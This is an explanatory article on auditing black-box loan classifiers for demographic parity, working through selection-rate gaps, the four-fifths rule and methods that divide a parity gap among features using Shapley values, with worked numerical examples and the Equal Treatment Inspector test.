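# Auditing black-box classifiers for demographic parity with post-hoc explanations

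## What an auditor measures and what an explanation adds

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. Banks, employers and public agencies use classifiers to decide, or to help staff decide, who gets a loan, an interview or a benefit. An audit for demographic parity checks whether a classifier favours one group of people over another, for example men over women. If the audit finds a difference, people usually want to know where it comes from. To find out, auditors have turned to post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a trained model's outputs that a separate method produces afterwards. According to *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026), research on fairness and research on explanation were mostly separate until about 2020.

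Suppose an auditor has black-box access to a bank's loan classifier, meaning the auditor can submit applications and see the answers but cannot see the code, weights or training data. Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *On Explaining Unfairness* that explanation methods that need only black-box access suit proprietary systems. The auditor also has a sample of applicants whose sex is recorded. Sex is the protected attribute here, the characteristic on which the audit compares groups.

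The auditor needs to know the applicants' sex even if the classifier never received it. In the United States, this data may not be available, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule on credit discrimination, *12 CFR Part 1002*, limits the collection of certain protected information. Even when sex is left out of the inputs, it can still influence a model's decisions through a proxy feature, an input that is not the protected attribute but is statistically associated with it. Fragkathoulas and colleagues give postal codes as a proxy for race and keywords in a résumé as a proxy for gender. In a loan application, occupation or weekly working hours might be proxies for sex.

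### Measuring the gap

The auditor submits the applications of 500 men and 500 women to the classifier, which approves 225 of the men and 180 of the women. The selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, is therefore 45% for men and 36% for women. The parity gap is 9 percentage points, whereas demographic parity would require a gap of zero.

Some gap would appear by chance even if the classifier approved men and women at the same rate among all the bank's applicants. The standard error measures how far a gap from samples of this size typically strays from the true one:

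$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{500} + \frac{0.36 \times 0.64}{500}} \approx 0.031$$

The standard error is about 3.1 points, so a 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either side) runs from roughly 3 to 15 points. The interval excludes zero, so the auditor has good evidence of a real gap but only a loose idea of its size. With 100 people in each group and the same two rates, the standard error would be 6.9 points and the interval would run from about −4 to 23, which is compatible with no gap. Both calculations assume that the sample resembles the people who apply to the bank. If the auditor drew it from one branch, the results apply only to that branch.

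For yes/no decisions, demographic parity requires only equal selection rates between groups. The requirement is stricter for the scores that many classifiers also return. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) defines parity as statistical independence between the model's output and the protected attribute, so the whole distribution of scores must match between groups, not just the average. If every woman scores 50 while half the men score 20 and half score 80, the averages are equal, but a cut-off of 60 approves half the men and no women.

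Auditors have several statistics for comparing whole distributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap in selection rates at any cut-off. For scores between 0 and 1, the Wasserstein distance is the average absolute gap across all cut-offs. The Mann–Whitney test is based on how often a randomly chosen man outscores a randomly chosen woman.

### The four-fifths rule

A ratio is the other common way to express the result. In the example it is 36/45, or 0.80, which is exactly the well-known threshold in EEOC (2024), the codified text of hiring guidelines that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and other agencies adopted in 1978. Under these guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", and generally do not treat a rate above four-fifths that way. The guidelines don't say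 how to treat a rate of exactly four-fifths. If the classifier had approved one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.796, which agencies would generally treat as evidence of adverse impact if the bank were an employer.

The 1,000 applications in this audit are too few to estimate the ratio that precisely, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.93. The ratio also doesn't show the size of the gap. Approval rates of 5% and 4% also give 0.80, though they differ by only one percentage point. Under the guidelines, smaller differences can still count as adverse impact when they are both statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count when they are based on small numbers. The four-fifths figure is a rule of thumb for deciding what to look at, and the auditor should report the gap and its interval alongside the ratio.

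Its legal standing is in dispute. On June 9 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), part of the US Justice Department, concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 to rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts, effective January 2027. The guidelines never governed loans, but credit law has moved in the same direction. In April 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test", under which unequal results could count as discrimination without proof of intent, from its credit rule. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026), in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, gave July 21 as the effective date and thought it unclear whether courts would accept the bureau's reading. These disputes concern the legal obligations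 a gap creates for a lender or employer and don't affect how the gap is measured.

### Why demographic parity is a contested standard

An older objection than the legal one, from philosophers and computer scientists, is that demographic parity ignores whether the groups differ in what the decision is supposed to reward. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues point out that it can give groups with different levels of merit the same expected outcome, which many people would call unfair. Mougan and colleagues add an argument from the liberal tradition of Friedman and Nozick, in which fairness means treating individuals alike whatever the results. They argue that a model may have to prefer members of one group over another to equalize outcomes.

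Equal opportunity is an alternative standard that addresses the complaint about merit. It compares selection rates only among people who deserve the favourable decision, in this case applicants who would repay. Suppose that 250 of the 500 men and 200 of the 500 women would repay. The classifier approves 200 of those men and 160 of those women, along with 25 men and 20 women who would default, which gives the 225 and 180 approvals in the audit. It has approved 80% of the creditworthy applicants of each sex, so equal opportunity holds exactly, even though the parity gap is still 9 percentage points.

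To find this out, however, the auditor would need true labels, which here means knowing who would have repaid. A bank learns this only about the people it lends to, and the classifier refused 595 of the 1,000 applicants in this sample. Mougan and colleagues give the difficulty of obtaining labels after deployment as a reason to prefer measures that don't need them. Demographic parity needs only the model's outputs and the protected attribute, which is a large part of its appeal to an outside auditor. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues cite results showing that parity, equal error rates and equally reliable predictions cannot in general all hold at once, and they treat the choice among them as a matter of ethical values.

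A parity gap describes a classifier's outputs, and whether it is unjust depends partly on its cause. A gap caused by the model's reliance on income may be easier to defend than one caused by its reliance on an applicant's first name.

### What the explanation is for

The auditor measured the difference without an explanation, using only 1,000 answers and a record of each applicant's sex. The explanation is meant to identify the features that produce the difference.

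The hiring guidelines contain an older version of this two-step procedure. Agencies first look at the "bottom line", the selection rates of the whole process, and if these show adverse impact, they expect the employer to evaluate the individual components. The June 2026 opinion places a similar burden on people who bring a claim. According to the Justice Department's summary, they must show that a specific practice caused the unequal outcomes and identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal results.

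An investigator of a hiring process can start by comparing the pass rates of the written test and the interview. A loan classifier has no separate pass rates for income and years in a job. It combines them, perhaps so that the effect of one depends on the value of the other, and returns a single answer. An auditor who wants to credit part of the result to each feature therefore needs a rule for dividing it.

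### The Shapley value

The most widely used rule for dividing a model's output among its features comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a group's joint earnings among its players. When the rule is applied to a classifier, the players are the features and the earnings are the model's output for one person. Each feature's share is called its attribution.

For example, a model might score applicants from 0 to 100 using two features, income and years in the current job, with an average score of 40. When income is fixed at one applicant's value and years in the job varies over other people's values, the average score is 55. When only years in the job is fixed, it is 50. With both fixed, the score is the applicant's actual score of 75. Income therefore adds 15 points if it is fixed first and 25 if it is fixed second, while years in the job adds 10 if fixed first and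 20 if fixed second. Averaging over the two orders gives income an attribution of 20 and years in the job an attribution of 15.

For a model with $p$ features, let $N$ be the set of all of them, let $T$ be any subset, and let $\mathrm{val}(T)$ be the average output when the features in $T$ are fixed at the applicant's values. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$S_j = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(p-|T|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl(\mathrm{val}(T \cup \{j\}) - \mathrm{val}(T)\bigr)$$

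The difference in brackets is what feature $j$ adds when the features in $T$ are already included. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $T$ come before $j$.

The attributions add up to the applicant's output minus the average output. In the example, 20 and 15 make 35, which is 75 minus 40. Game theorists call this property efficiency, and explanation researchers often call it additivity. It makes Shapley values attractive for audits because they leave no part of the output unassigned. An auditor can average the attributions within each group to divide the parity gap among the features, or train a second classifier, called an inspector, to guess applicants' sex from the attributions.

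A model usually cannot run with a feature missing, so the software fills in a value from the background data, a reference sample of other people. To compute $\mathrm{val}(T)$, it combines the applicant's values for the features in $T$ with one sampled person's values for the rest, queries the model, and repeats this for other people in the sample. The average output in the additivity property is taken over the same sample.

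The effect of this choice is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. If the software draws the stand-ins without regard to the applicant's other features, the formula reduces to

$$S_j = \beta_j\,(x_j - \mu_j)$$

where $\beta_j$ is the coefficient, $x_j$ the applicant's value and $\mu_j$ the mean in the background data. Let income carry half a point per thousand dollars, and take an applicant who earns 50 thousand. Against a background of all applicants, with a mean income of 46 thousand, income has an attribution of +2 points. Against a background of approved applicants, with a mean of 60 thousand, it has an attribution of −5. The model and the applicant are the same in both cases. An attribution always answers a comparison, and an audit report that does not name the background data has left out half of it.

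Exact Shapley values also require many queries. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, so with 100 people in the background data the software needs roughly 100,000 queries to explain one applicant and about 100 million to explain all 1,000, whereas detecting the gap took only 1,000 queries. In practice, programs estimate the values from a sample of subsets or orders, but the number of queries still matters to an auditor whose access is metered. An auditor who has only a log of past decisions and cannot submit invented applications can measure the gap but cannot compute attributions in this way.

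LIME, the other method that appears often in audits, makes small random changes to one applicant's data, runs the classifier on the altered copies, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. Its coefficients serve as the explanation, and they describe the classifier only near that applicant. Fragkathoulas and colleagues call this kind of explanation a surrogate.

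### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

Mougan and colleagues describe the Shapley value as the only attribution method that satisfies a short list of reasonable axioms. This is true for a given definition of $\mathrm{val}(T)$, but researchers disagree about which definition to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, cites a catalogue of four different "Shapley values" for explaining models. The distinction between two of them matters most for an audit.

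In the interventional variant, the software draws the absent features independently of the known ones, so it may pair an applicant's age of 22 with someone else's 25 years in a job. In the observational variant, it draws the absent features from their distribution among people who share the applicant's known values, so a 22-year-old gets a job history that a 22-year-old could have. The two variants give the same result when features are statistically independent, which they seldom are in data about people.

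For example, a model might output an applicant's income, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The auditor also has data on rent, which the model does not use but which has a correlation of 0.8 with income. For an applicant one standard deviation above the mean on both, the interventional variant gives income an attribution of 1 and rent an attribution of 0. In the observational variant, assuming normally distributed data, knowing the rent alone raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, and knowing it after the income adds nothing. Rent therefore gets the average of these two contributions, 0.4, even though the model does not use it, and income gets 0.6.

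Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) produced the same effect with real data in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using American health survey records on 25,535 people. Body mass index, which was not an input, had an interventional attribution of zero, while the observational variant gave it some importance and the other features less.

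In a parity audit, this can seem like a defect or exactly what the auditor needs. Suppose the feature is sex instead of body mass index. If the bank has kept sex out of its model, the interventional attribution of sex is zero for every applicant, because changing the recorded sex doesn't change the output. It is zero however wide the parity gap is, so it is not evidence of parity. An observational attribution can be non-zero when the model uses proxies for sex. Chen and colleagues suggest using it to detect this kind of hidden dependence, though they concede that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find proxies.

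The interventional variant queries the model about people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 25 years in a job, and the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary because its training data included no such cases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that specialists disagree about which variant to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional variant for almost all purposes because they argue that the observational one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the observational one for risk management because impossible cases can produce implausibly large attributions for strongly correlated features.

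Chen and colleagues think each camp is right about a different task, and they ran an experiment for each task. In the first, they trained a model to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, then reset up to ten of them, in that order, to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. The design nearly guarantees this result, because for a linear model the interventional attribution equals, up to sign, the change that resetting a feature produces. Still, this property is the right one for an applicant who wants to know what would change the lender's decision.

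In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues took gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew the true causes. They then trained a Lasso model, which tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it spread credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped.

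An auditor of a loan classifier has some interest in both which inputs the model uses and which differences between men and women reach the decisions through the data. The interventional variant, which SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, applies by default, suits the first question, and the observational variant is closer to the second. Chen and colleagues also found that a different training method, Elastic Net, was enough to spread credit among correlated genes, even under the interventional variant. Two banks could therefore hold the same data, approve nearly the same people and show the same parity gap, while an auditor traced the gap to one feature at the first bank and to several at the second.

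## Dividing a parity gap among the features

A Shapley calculation explains the model's output for one applicant, but a parity gap is a difference between two groups. Scott Lundberg, a co-creator of the SHAP software, described the simplest way to connect the two in SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* (2020). The auditor computes every applicant's attributions against the same background data, then averages each feature's attributions separately for women and men. The women's average minus the men's is that feature's contribution to the gap.

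### Why the contributions add up

Let $f(x)$ be the output for applicant $x$, $S_j(x)$ the attribution of feature $j$, and $c$ the average output over the background data. The first line below is the additivity property. Averaging it over the women ($W$) and over the men ($M$) and subtracting gives the second:

$$f(x) = c + \sum_j S_j(x)$$

$$\bar f_W - \bar f_M = \sum_j \bigl(\bar S_{j,W} - \bar S_{j,M}\bigr)$$

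The constant $c$ cancels because it is the same for everyone, so both groups need the same background data. If an auditor explained the women against a background of women and the men against a background of men, the contributions would add up to zero however wide the gap was.

Take a model that scores applicants from 0 to 1. It adds 0.10 for every ten thousand dollars of income and 0.05 for every year in the current job. The women in the sample earn ten thousand dollars less than the men on average, but they have 0.8 years more in their jobs. In a linear model the background means cancel too, so a feature's contribution is its coefficient times the difference between the group means:

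| Feature | Coefficient | Women's mean minus men's | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (ten thousands) | 0.10 | −1.0 | −0.10 |
| Years in job | 0.05 | +0.8 | +0.04 |
| Total | | | −0.06 |

The women score 0.06 lower on average. Percentages are confusing when contributions have opposite signs, because income here accounts for 167% of the gap and years in the job for −67%. If the women had two more years in their jobs than the men, the contributions would be −0.10 and +0.10, and there would be no gap. SHAP's article counts revealing such offsetting contributions as an advantage of the method, because individuals can lose out even when the group averages match.

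Each contribution is a difference between two averages, so the auditor can calculate its standard error. Suppose the two features' attributions each have a standard deviation of 0.15 within each group of 500 and vary independently. The 95% interval for income's contribution then runs from about −0.12 to −0.08, and the interval for the whole gap from about −0.09 to −0.03. The gap's interval is wider because the scores also vary with time in the job. For the same reason, according to SHAP's article, a contribution can be statistically clearer than the total when one feature is responsible for the disparity.

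In a nonlinear model, the choice of background data can change how the gap is divided among the features. Suppose a model multiplies income in tens of thousands by years in the job. Every man earns 50 thousand and has four years in the job, for a score of 20, while every woman earns 40 thousand and has three years, for a score of 12. If the background applicant earns 100 thousand and has two years in the job, the software attributes the whole 8-point gap to years in the job. If the background applicant earns 20 thousand and has ten years, it attributes the whole gap to income. An extra year adds more to a high earner's score in this model, so the result depends on whose income the software uses while it varies the years. An auditor can check for this problem by repeating the calculation with another plausible background.

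### A value function signed by group

In *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) build the comparison between groups into the Shapley formula instead of making it afterwards. They first give each applicant's output a sign and a weight:

$$g_a(x) = f(x)\,\frac{(-1)^a}{p(a)}$$

Here $a$ is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, and $p(a)$ is that group's share of the sample. With equal groups, the formula multiplies a woman's output by 2 and a man's by −2. If women made up only a fifth of the sample, the weights would be 5 and −1.25, so that each group as a whole still counted equally. The value of a subset of features $T$ is the average of $g_a$ when those features keep the applicant's values and the others, marked $x'$, come from the background data:

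$$v(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[g_a(x_T,\, x'_{N \setminus T})\bigr]$$

The auditor computes Shapley values from this function and averages them over all applicants. The averages, $\Phi_j$, obey a sum rule:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid a=0] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid a=1]$$

These are Lundberg's contributions in another form. An applicant's weight depends on that person's actual sex and stays fixed while the software swaps feature values, even if sex is one of the swapped features. The weight therefore multiplies the whole Shapley value, and

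$$\Phi_j = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{(-1)^a}{p(a)}\,S_j(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}[S_j \mid a=0] - \mathbb{E}[S_j \mid a=1]$$

The two methods give the same numbers when they use the same model output, background data and variant of the Shapley value. Begley and colleagues use the interventional variant for clarity, though they consider the observational one more natural.

The signed form is easy to adapt to other standards of fairness. To explain a gap in equal opportunity, the auditor applies the same steps only to applicants who would repay, which requires true labels. For conditional demographic parity, the auditor compares people who share a characteristic that the auditor considers a fair basis for different treatment, such as the size of the loan they want. The contributions then add up to the gap that remains among those people.

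Begley and colleagues also point out that a developer cannot hide a gap by manipulating the features' contributions, because the contributions must still add up to the gap. When they retrained a model on census data to ignore sex, its contribution shifted to marital status and relationship, while the total hardly changed. A developer can therefore still change how the gap is divided among the features, which is what an auditor computes the contributions to find out.

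Both methods need accurate averages for each group but not accurate attributions for each applicant, so they take far fewer queries than the 100 million needed to explain 1,000 applicants exactly. The auditor can pair each applicant with one random person from the background data and replace that person's values with the applicant's, one feature at a time in random order, crediting each change in the output to the feature just replaced. With ten features, this takes 11 queries per applicant, or 11,000 for all 1,000. The result for any single applicant is very noisy, but averaging over 500 people reduces the noise. Begley and colleagues likewise estimated their values from samples of subsets and background cases.

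Fragkathoulas and colleagues note that dividing the gap among features ignores the causal links between them. If sex affects occupation, occupation affects income and the model uses only income, the interventional method assigns the whole gap to income. They describe an alternative called FACTS, which divides the gap among causal paths from the protected attribute to the outcome, such as the one from sex through occupation and income. To use FACTS, auditors need a credible account of what causes what, which they cannot get by querying the classifier.

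### Groups first, then features

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues reach the same kind of result with a different method, borrowed from research on income inequality. In the first of its two stages, the players are the groups themselves. A group's value is its selection rate divided by the rate a random classifier would achieve. They set this baseline at 0.5 if both outcomes are equally common and otherwise at the share of people who deserve the favourable outcome.

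In the bank's sample, 450 of the 1,000 applicants would repay, so the baseline is 0.45. The selection rates of 45% for men, 36% for women and 40.5% overall become values of 1.00, 0.80 and 0.90. With no group included the value is zero. The Shapley value of the men is then

$$\varphi_{\text{men}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\text{both}) + v(\text{men}) - v(\text{women})\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.90 + 1.00 - 0.80) = 0.55$$

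The same formula with the groups exchanged gives the women 0.35. The two groups' values add up to 0.90 and differ by 0.20, which is the 9-point parity gap divided by 0.45. This stage restates the gap on another scale to prepare for the next stage, in which the features are the players and each group's value is divided among them. A feature's contribution is its share of the men's value minus its share of the women's value, and the contributions add up to 0.20.

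The second stage of Amri-Jouidel and colleagues' method requires the selection rates of classifiers that use only some of the features, and they describe training one on each subset. *Explaining contributions of features towards unfairness in classifiers* (Pelegrina, Siraj and colleagues, 2024) also leaves features out during training. Ten features have 1,023 non-empty subsets, each needing its own classifier, and an auditor with black-box access does not have the training data.

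Retraining also changes what the auditor learns, from how the bank's existing model uses a feature to what models the bank might have built without it. As in the observational variant, a feature the bank's model ignores, such as rent, could then receive part of the gap because it is correlated with income. The auditor can avoid this by keeping the two-stage arithmetic but filling in absent features from the background data, which tests the bank's existing model. The contributions are then Lundberg's, computed on yes/no decisions and divided by the baseline.

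#### Reading the two columns

The two-stage method reports a figure for each group as well as the difference between them, and Amri-Jouidel and colleagues argue that this helps in choosing a remedy. If income raises acceptance for both sexes but more for men, they write, reducing its role narrows the gap by making both groups worse off. If marital status contributes positively for men and negatively for women, reducing its role would lower men's acceptance rate and raise women's, which many regulators would prefer.

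A feature can contribute negatively to the women's value even when it helps women, because the formula for that value subtracts the men's. Suppose a feature raises the men's relative selection rate by 0.40 and the women's by 0.10, and the groups are of equal size, so the overall rate rises by 0.25. The feature's contribution to the women's value is half of 0.25 + 0.10 − 0.40, or −0.025, yet reducing its role would lower the women's selection rate. An auditor who wants to know how a feature affects women should decompose their selection rate directly, as Pelegrina and colleagues do with each group's performance measures.

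#### The test for each feature

A more useful addition is a significance test. For feature $k$, let $C^k_{\text{men}}$ and $C^k_{\text{women}}$ be the two contributions and $\widehat V_k$ the estimated variance of their difference. The test statistic is

$$Z_k = \frac{C^k_{\text{men}} - C^k_{\text{women}}}{\sqrt{\widehat V_k}}$$

If the feature contributes equally to both groups, $Z_k$ follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. The two contributions are correlated because the same applicants appear in every calculation, and the variance formula has to account for this. At the first stage, the test is the ordinary comparison of two proportions.

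The test treats the trained classifiers as fixed and accounts only for the uncertainty from sampling applicants. It also examines one feature at a time, so an auditor who tests ten features at the 5% level has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if no feature contributes and the tests are independent.

#### Faster rules than the Shapley value

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues extend their method to a family of division rules that includes the Shapley value. In all of them the parts add up to the total, interchangeable features receive equal parts, and the division of a sum of two games is the sum of their divisions. The fastest rule in the family is the Equal Surplus value. It gives each feature what it produces alone and divides whatever is left equally:

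$$ES_j = v(\{j\}) + \frac{1}{p}\Bigl(v(N) - \sum_i v(\{i\})\Bigr)$$

For ten features it needs the value of each feature alone and of all ten together, 11 values instead of more than a thousand.

The Equal Surplus value is faster to compute than the Shapley value, but it can mislead an auditor by attributing part of the gap to a feature that has no effect on decisions. Suppose income alone would produce a gap of 4 points and years in the job alone a gap of 2, while together they produce the full 9. A third feature, the applicant's phone company, never changes a decision. The Equal Surplus value divides the remaining 3 points equally among the three features, so it attributes 5 points to income, 3 to years in the job and 1, a ninth of the gap, to the phone company. The corresponding Shapley values are 5.5, 3.5 and 0.

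To make their findings more robust, the researchers compute five rules from the family and count a feature as a source of unfairness if at least three find a significant difference. The five results are not fully independent, because the Consensus value is the average of the Shapley and Equal Surplus values. Using the researchers' variance formula saves more time than choosing a faster rule does. On census data with four features, testing all five rules with the formula took about 8 minutes. The usual alternative, a bootstrap that repeated the calculation on 1,000 resampled datasets, took between 78 and 99 minutes for each rule.

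### When every contribution is zero and the gap is not

Mougan and colleagues object to comparing attributions feature by feature. They prove that equal attributions for each feature are neither necessary nor sufficient for demographic parity.

Their counterexample to sufficiency uses two fair coin flips, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each worth 0 or 1. The model's score is $X_1 - X_2$. The protected attribute is whether the two flips match, so half the population belongs to each group. There are four equally common kinds of people:

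| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Group | Score | Attribution of $X_1$ | Attribution of $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Match | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | Match | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | No match | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | No match | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The attributions of $X_1$ and $X_2$ each average zero in both groups, so Lundberg's method assigns each feature a contribution of zero. Comparing whole distributions instead of averages doesn't help, because in both groups each feature has an attribution of −0.5 for half the people and +0.5 for the other half. Yet a bank that approved scores above 0.5 would approve none of the people whose flips match and half of those whose flips do not, a parity gap of 50 percentage points.

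The example is artificial, but a similar pattern is plausible in practice. Men and women could have the same distributions of age and of years in a job, so that neither feature alone would distinguish the groups. The two features together would still distinguish them if women more often combined a higher age with a short time in the job because they had taken a career break.

Feature contributions can differ between groups even when a model satisfies parity. Mougan and colleagues give the example of a model that adds two features. In one group the first feature averages −2 and the second +2, and in the other group their distributions are swapped. The total has the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds. But measured against a background of the whole population, the features contribute 4 and −4 to the gap between groups. These offsetting contributions do not show that the model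 violates parity, although they may be worth knowing about in an audit. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues accept that contributions can cancel in this way. They prove that every feature's contributions match across groups in every restricted version of the model exactly when parity holds in every restricted version, which is a much stricter condition than parity for the model itself.

The coin-flip example is consistent with the proof that contributions add up to the gap in average output. The average score is zero in both groups, so the gap in average score is zero, and Lundberg's method divides it correctly. Selection rates differ by 50 points, but the method was applied to the scores rather than the selection decisions.

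### Which output to decompose

The auditor can apply the same method to the decision, coded as 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. In the coin-flip example, the bank approves only people with $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 0$, a quarter of the population. For one of these people, fixing either flip at that person's value raises the average approval rate from 0.25 to 0.50, and fixing the other as well raises it to 1. Each flip therefore adds 0.25 if it is fixed first and 0.50 if it is fixed second, so its attribution is the average, 0.375.

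The same calculation for the other three kinds of people gives each flip an average attribution of +0.125 in the group without a match and −0.125 in the group with one, so each flip contributes 25 points to the 50-point gap. This answers the objection about sufficiency for decisions, because the average of a yes/no output is the selection rate, and if every contribution is zero, the selection rates must be equal. Parity can also hold when the contributions are not zero, because they can cancel.

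The published methods differ in the output they decompose, and the differences can be large. Lundberg's example, a simulated credit model, uses log-odds, which is log(p/(1 − p)) for an outcome with probability p. Begley and colleagues use the predicted probability. They note that the gap in average probability equals the gap in selection rates only if the classifier makes each decision at random with the predicted probability. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues and Pelegrina and colleagues use decisions made at a cut-off.

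Suppose a model gives every man a 70% probability of repaying, half the women 99% and the other half 20%. The women's average log-odds are higher than the men's (1.60 against 0.85), but their average probability is lower (59.5% against 70%). If the bank approves anyone above 50%, it approves all the men and half the women. An auditor who decomposed the gap in log-odds would be explaining an advantage for women, even though the bank approves them less often.

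A decomposition of decisions is specific to one cut-off. If the bank in the coin-flip example lowered its cut-off from 0.5 to −0.5, it would approve everyone whose flips match and half of the others. The gap would be the same size but reversed, and each flip's contribution would change from +25 to −25 points. For this reason, Pelegrina and colleagues recompute the contributions over a range of cut-offs. A lender can change its cut-off without changing its model, so an auditor who can see the scores should include nearby cut-offs in the report. Strict parity, meaning identical score distributions, requires the contributions to add up to zero at every cut-off.

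Working with decisions has drawbacks. A feature that lowers women's scores without pushing anyone below the cut-off has no effect on the result, though it might if the policy changed slightly. The bank's 9-point gap has a standard error of about 3 points, and if ten features share it, many of their contributions may be too small to distinguish from zero. A cut-off also makes the output nonlinear even when the score is linear, so the choice of background data can affect the division even where it would not affect a division of the scores.

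An auditor of a loan classifier should still decompose the decision at the bank's cut-off, because applicants receive that decision and the selection rates measure it. If the bank also uses the score to set interest rates, the score affects applicants directly and needs its own decomposition. In either case, the auditor can check the result by adding up the contributions and comparing the total with the gap the audit reported. For this bank the total should be 9 percentage points, apart from sampling error in the attributions. If it is 0.06 on a scale of average scores, the contributions explain some other difference between men and women.

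## Testing whether explanations differ between groups

Comparing attributions one feature at a time missed the difference between the groups in the coin-flip example, where the two attributions always had opposite signs when the flips matched and the same sign when they did not. In March 2023, Mougan and colleagues proposed a test, the Demographic Parity Inspector, that compares the attributions jointly. The auditor trains a second classifier, the inspector, to predict each applicant's sex from all of that applicant's attributions. If it predicts sex better than chance for applicants outside its training data, the explanations differ between men and women.

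The researchers first presented the inspector as a way to find out whether a model violates demographic parity and which features are responsible. nobias' *Fairness Audits*, the reference page of a software package that implements it, still describes it this way. This overstates what the inspector can show, because it can beat chance even when a model satisfies parity. Later versions of the paper keep the procedure but use it to test for equal treatment, defined as statistical independence between the vector of attributions and the protected attribute. They call the classifier the Equal Treatment Inspector.

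The terms have changed since then. *Measuring the Impact of Equal Treatment as Blindness via Explanations Disparity*, a December 2024 workshop version by the same five researchers, named the measure "Explanation Disparity" and tied it to the liberal policy of treating people without directly considering their protected characteristics. Mougan Navarro's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, went back to "equal treatment". The thesis of a co-author, Ferrara (2026), *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, uses one term for the measure and the other for the classifier.

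### Running the test

The procedure has six steps:

1. Split the data at random into three parts.
2. Train the model on the first part. An outside auditor skips this step, because the bank has already trained its model on data of its own.
3. Compute the model's attributions for everyone in the second part, and train the inspector to predict the protected attribute from them.
4. Compute attributions for everyone in the third part, and use the inspector to score them.
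5. Calculate the AUC of those scores and test whether it exceeds 0.5.
6. If it does, find out which attributions the inspector relies on.

The AUC is the probability that the inspector scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1 means perfect separation. The auditor needs different applicants for steps 3 and 4 because a flexible inspector can memorise the applicants it trains on, which would push its AUC on those applicants above 0.5 even if the attributions were random numbers.

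With the bank's 1,000 applicants, the auditor could train the inspector on 500 and test it on the other 500, made up of 250 men and 250 women. If the inspector did no better than chance, its AUC would have a standard error of about 0.026, so an AUC above roughly 0.54 would be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

Mougan and colleagues use the Brunner–Munzel test, which ranks everyone by the inspector's score and checks whether members of one group tend to rank higher than members of the other. It doesn't assume that the two groups' score distributions have the same shape, as the more familiar Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test does, or that they are symmetric, as the Fligner–Policello test does. Earlier tests used the classifier's accuracy instead of its AUC, but accuracy can be misleading when the groups differ in size. If four-fifths of applicants are men, an inspector that always predicts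 "man" is right 80% of the time, but its AUC is 0.5, the same as chance. In simulations with groups of about equal size, tests using the AUC also detected small differences more often than tests using accuracy.

A significant result is evidence against equal treatment whichever inspector the auditor chose, because no inspector can beat chance, except by luck, if the attributions are independent of sex. A nonsignificant result, however, can depend on the choice of inspector, as the coin-flip example shows. A linear inspector adds up weighted attributions, and no weighted sum of the two flips' attributions ranks one group above the other, so its AUC is 0.5. An inspector that can take account of whether the signs agree separates the groups perfectly. When Mougan and colleagues tried seven kinds of inspector on one model of census incomes, the AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.82. An auditor who wants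 to report that the test found nothing should therefore try several inspectors, at least one nonlinear, and correct the significance level for the number of attempts.

### Software

Two Python packages implement the procedure. In one, Explanation Space, the auditor passes a trained model and an untrained inspector to a class called EqualTreatment, then fits the inspector with one command. The documentation's worked example uses 2,000 artificial data points with five features. It turns the first feature into a yes/no protected attribute and removes that feature from the model's inputs. The inspector reaches an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.5 when random labels replace the protected attribute.

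The documentation says the project is under active development, but there is little sign of it. The *explanationspace* page on PyPI, the public index from which Python users install software, lists version 0.0.2 and has the placeholder description "A small example package". In June 2026, pepy.tech showed two versions of the package and 5,165 downloads, including automated ones.

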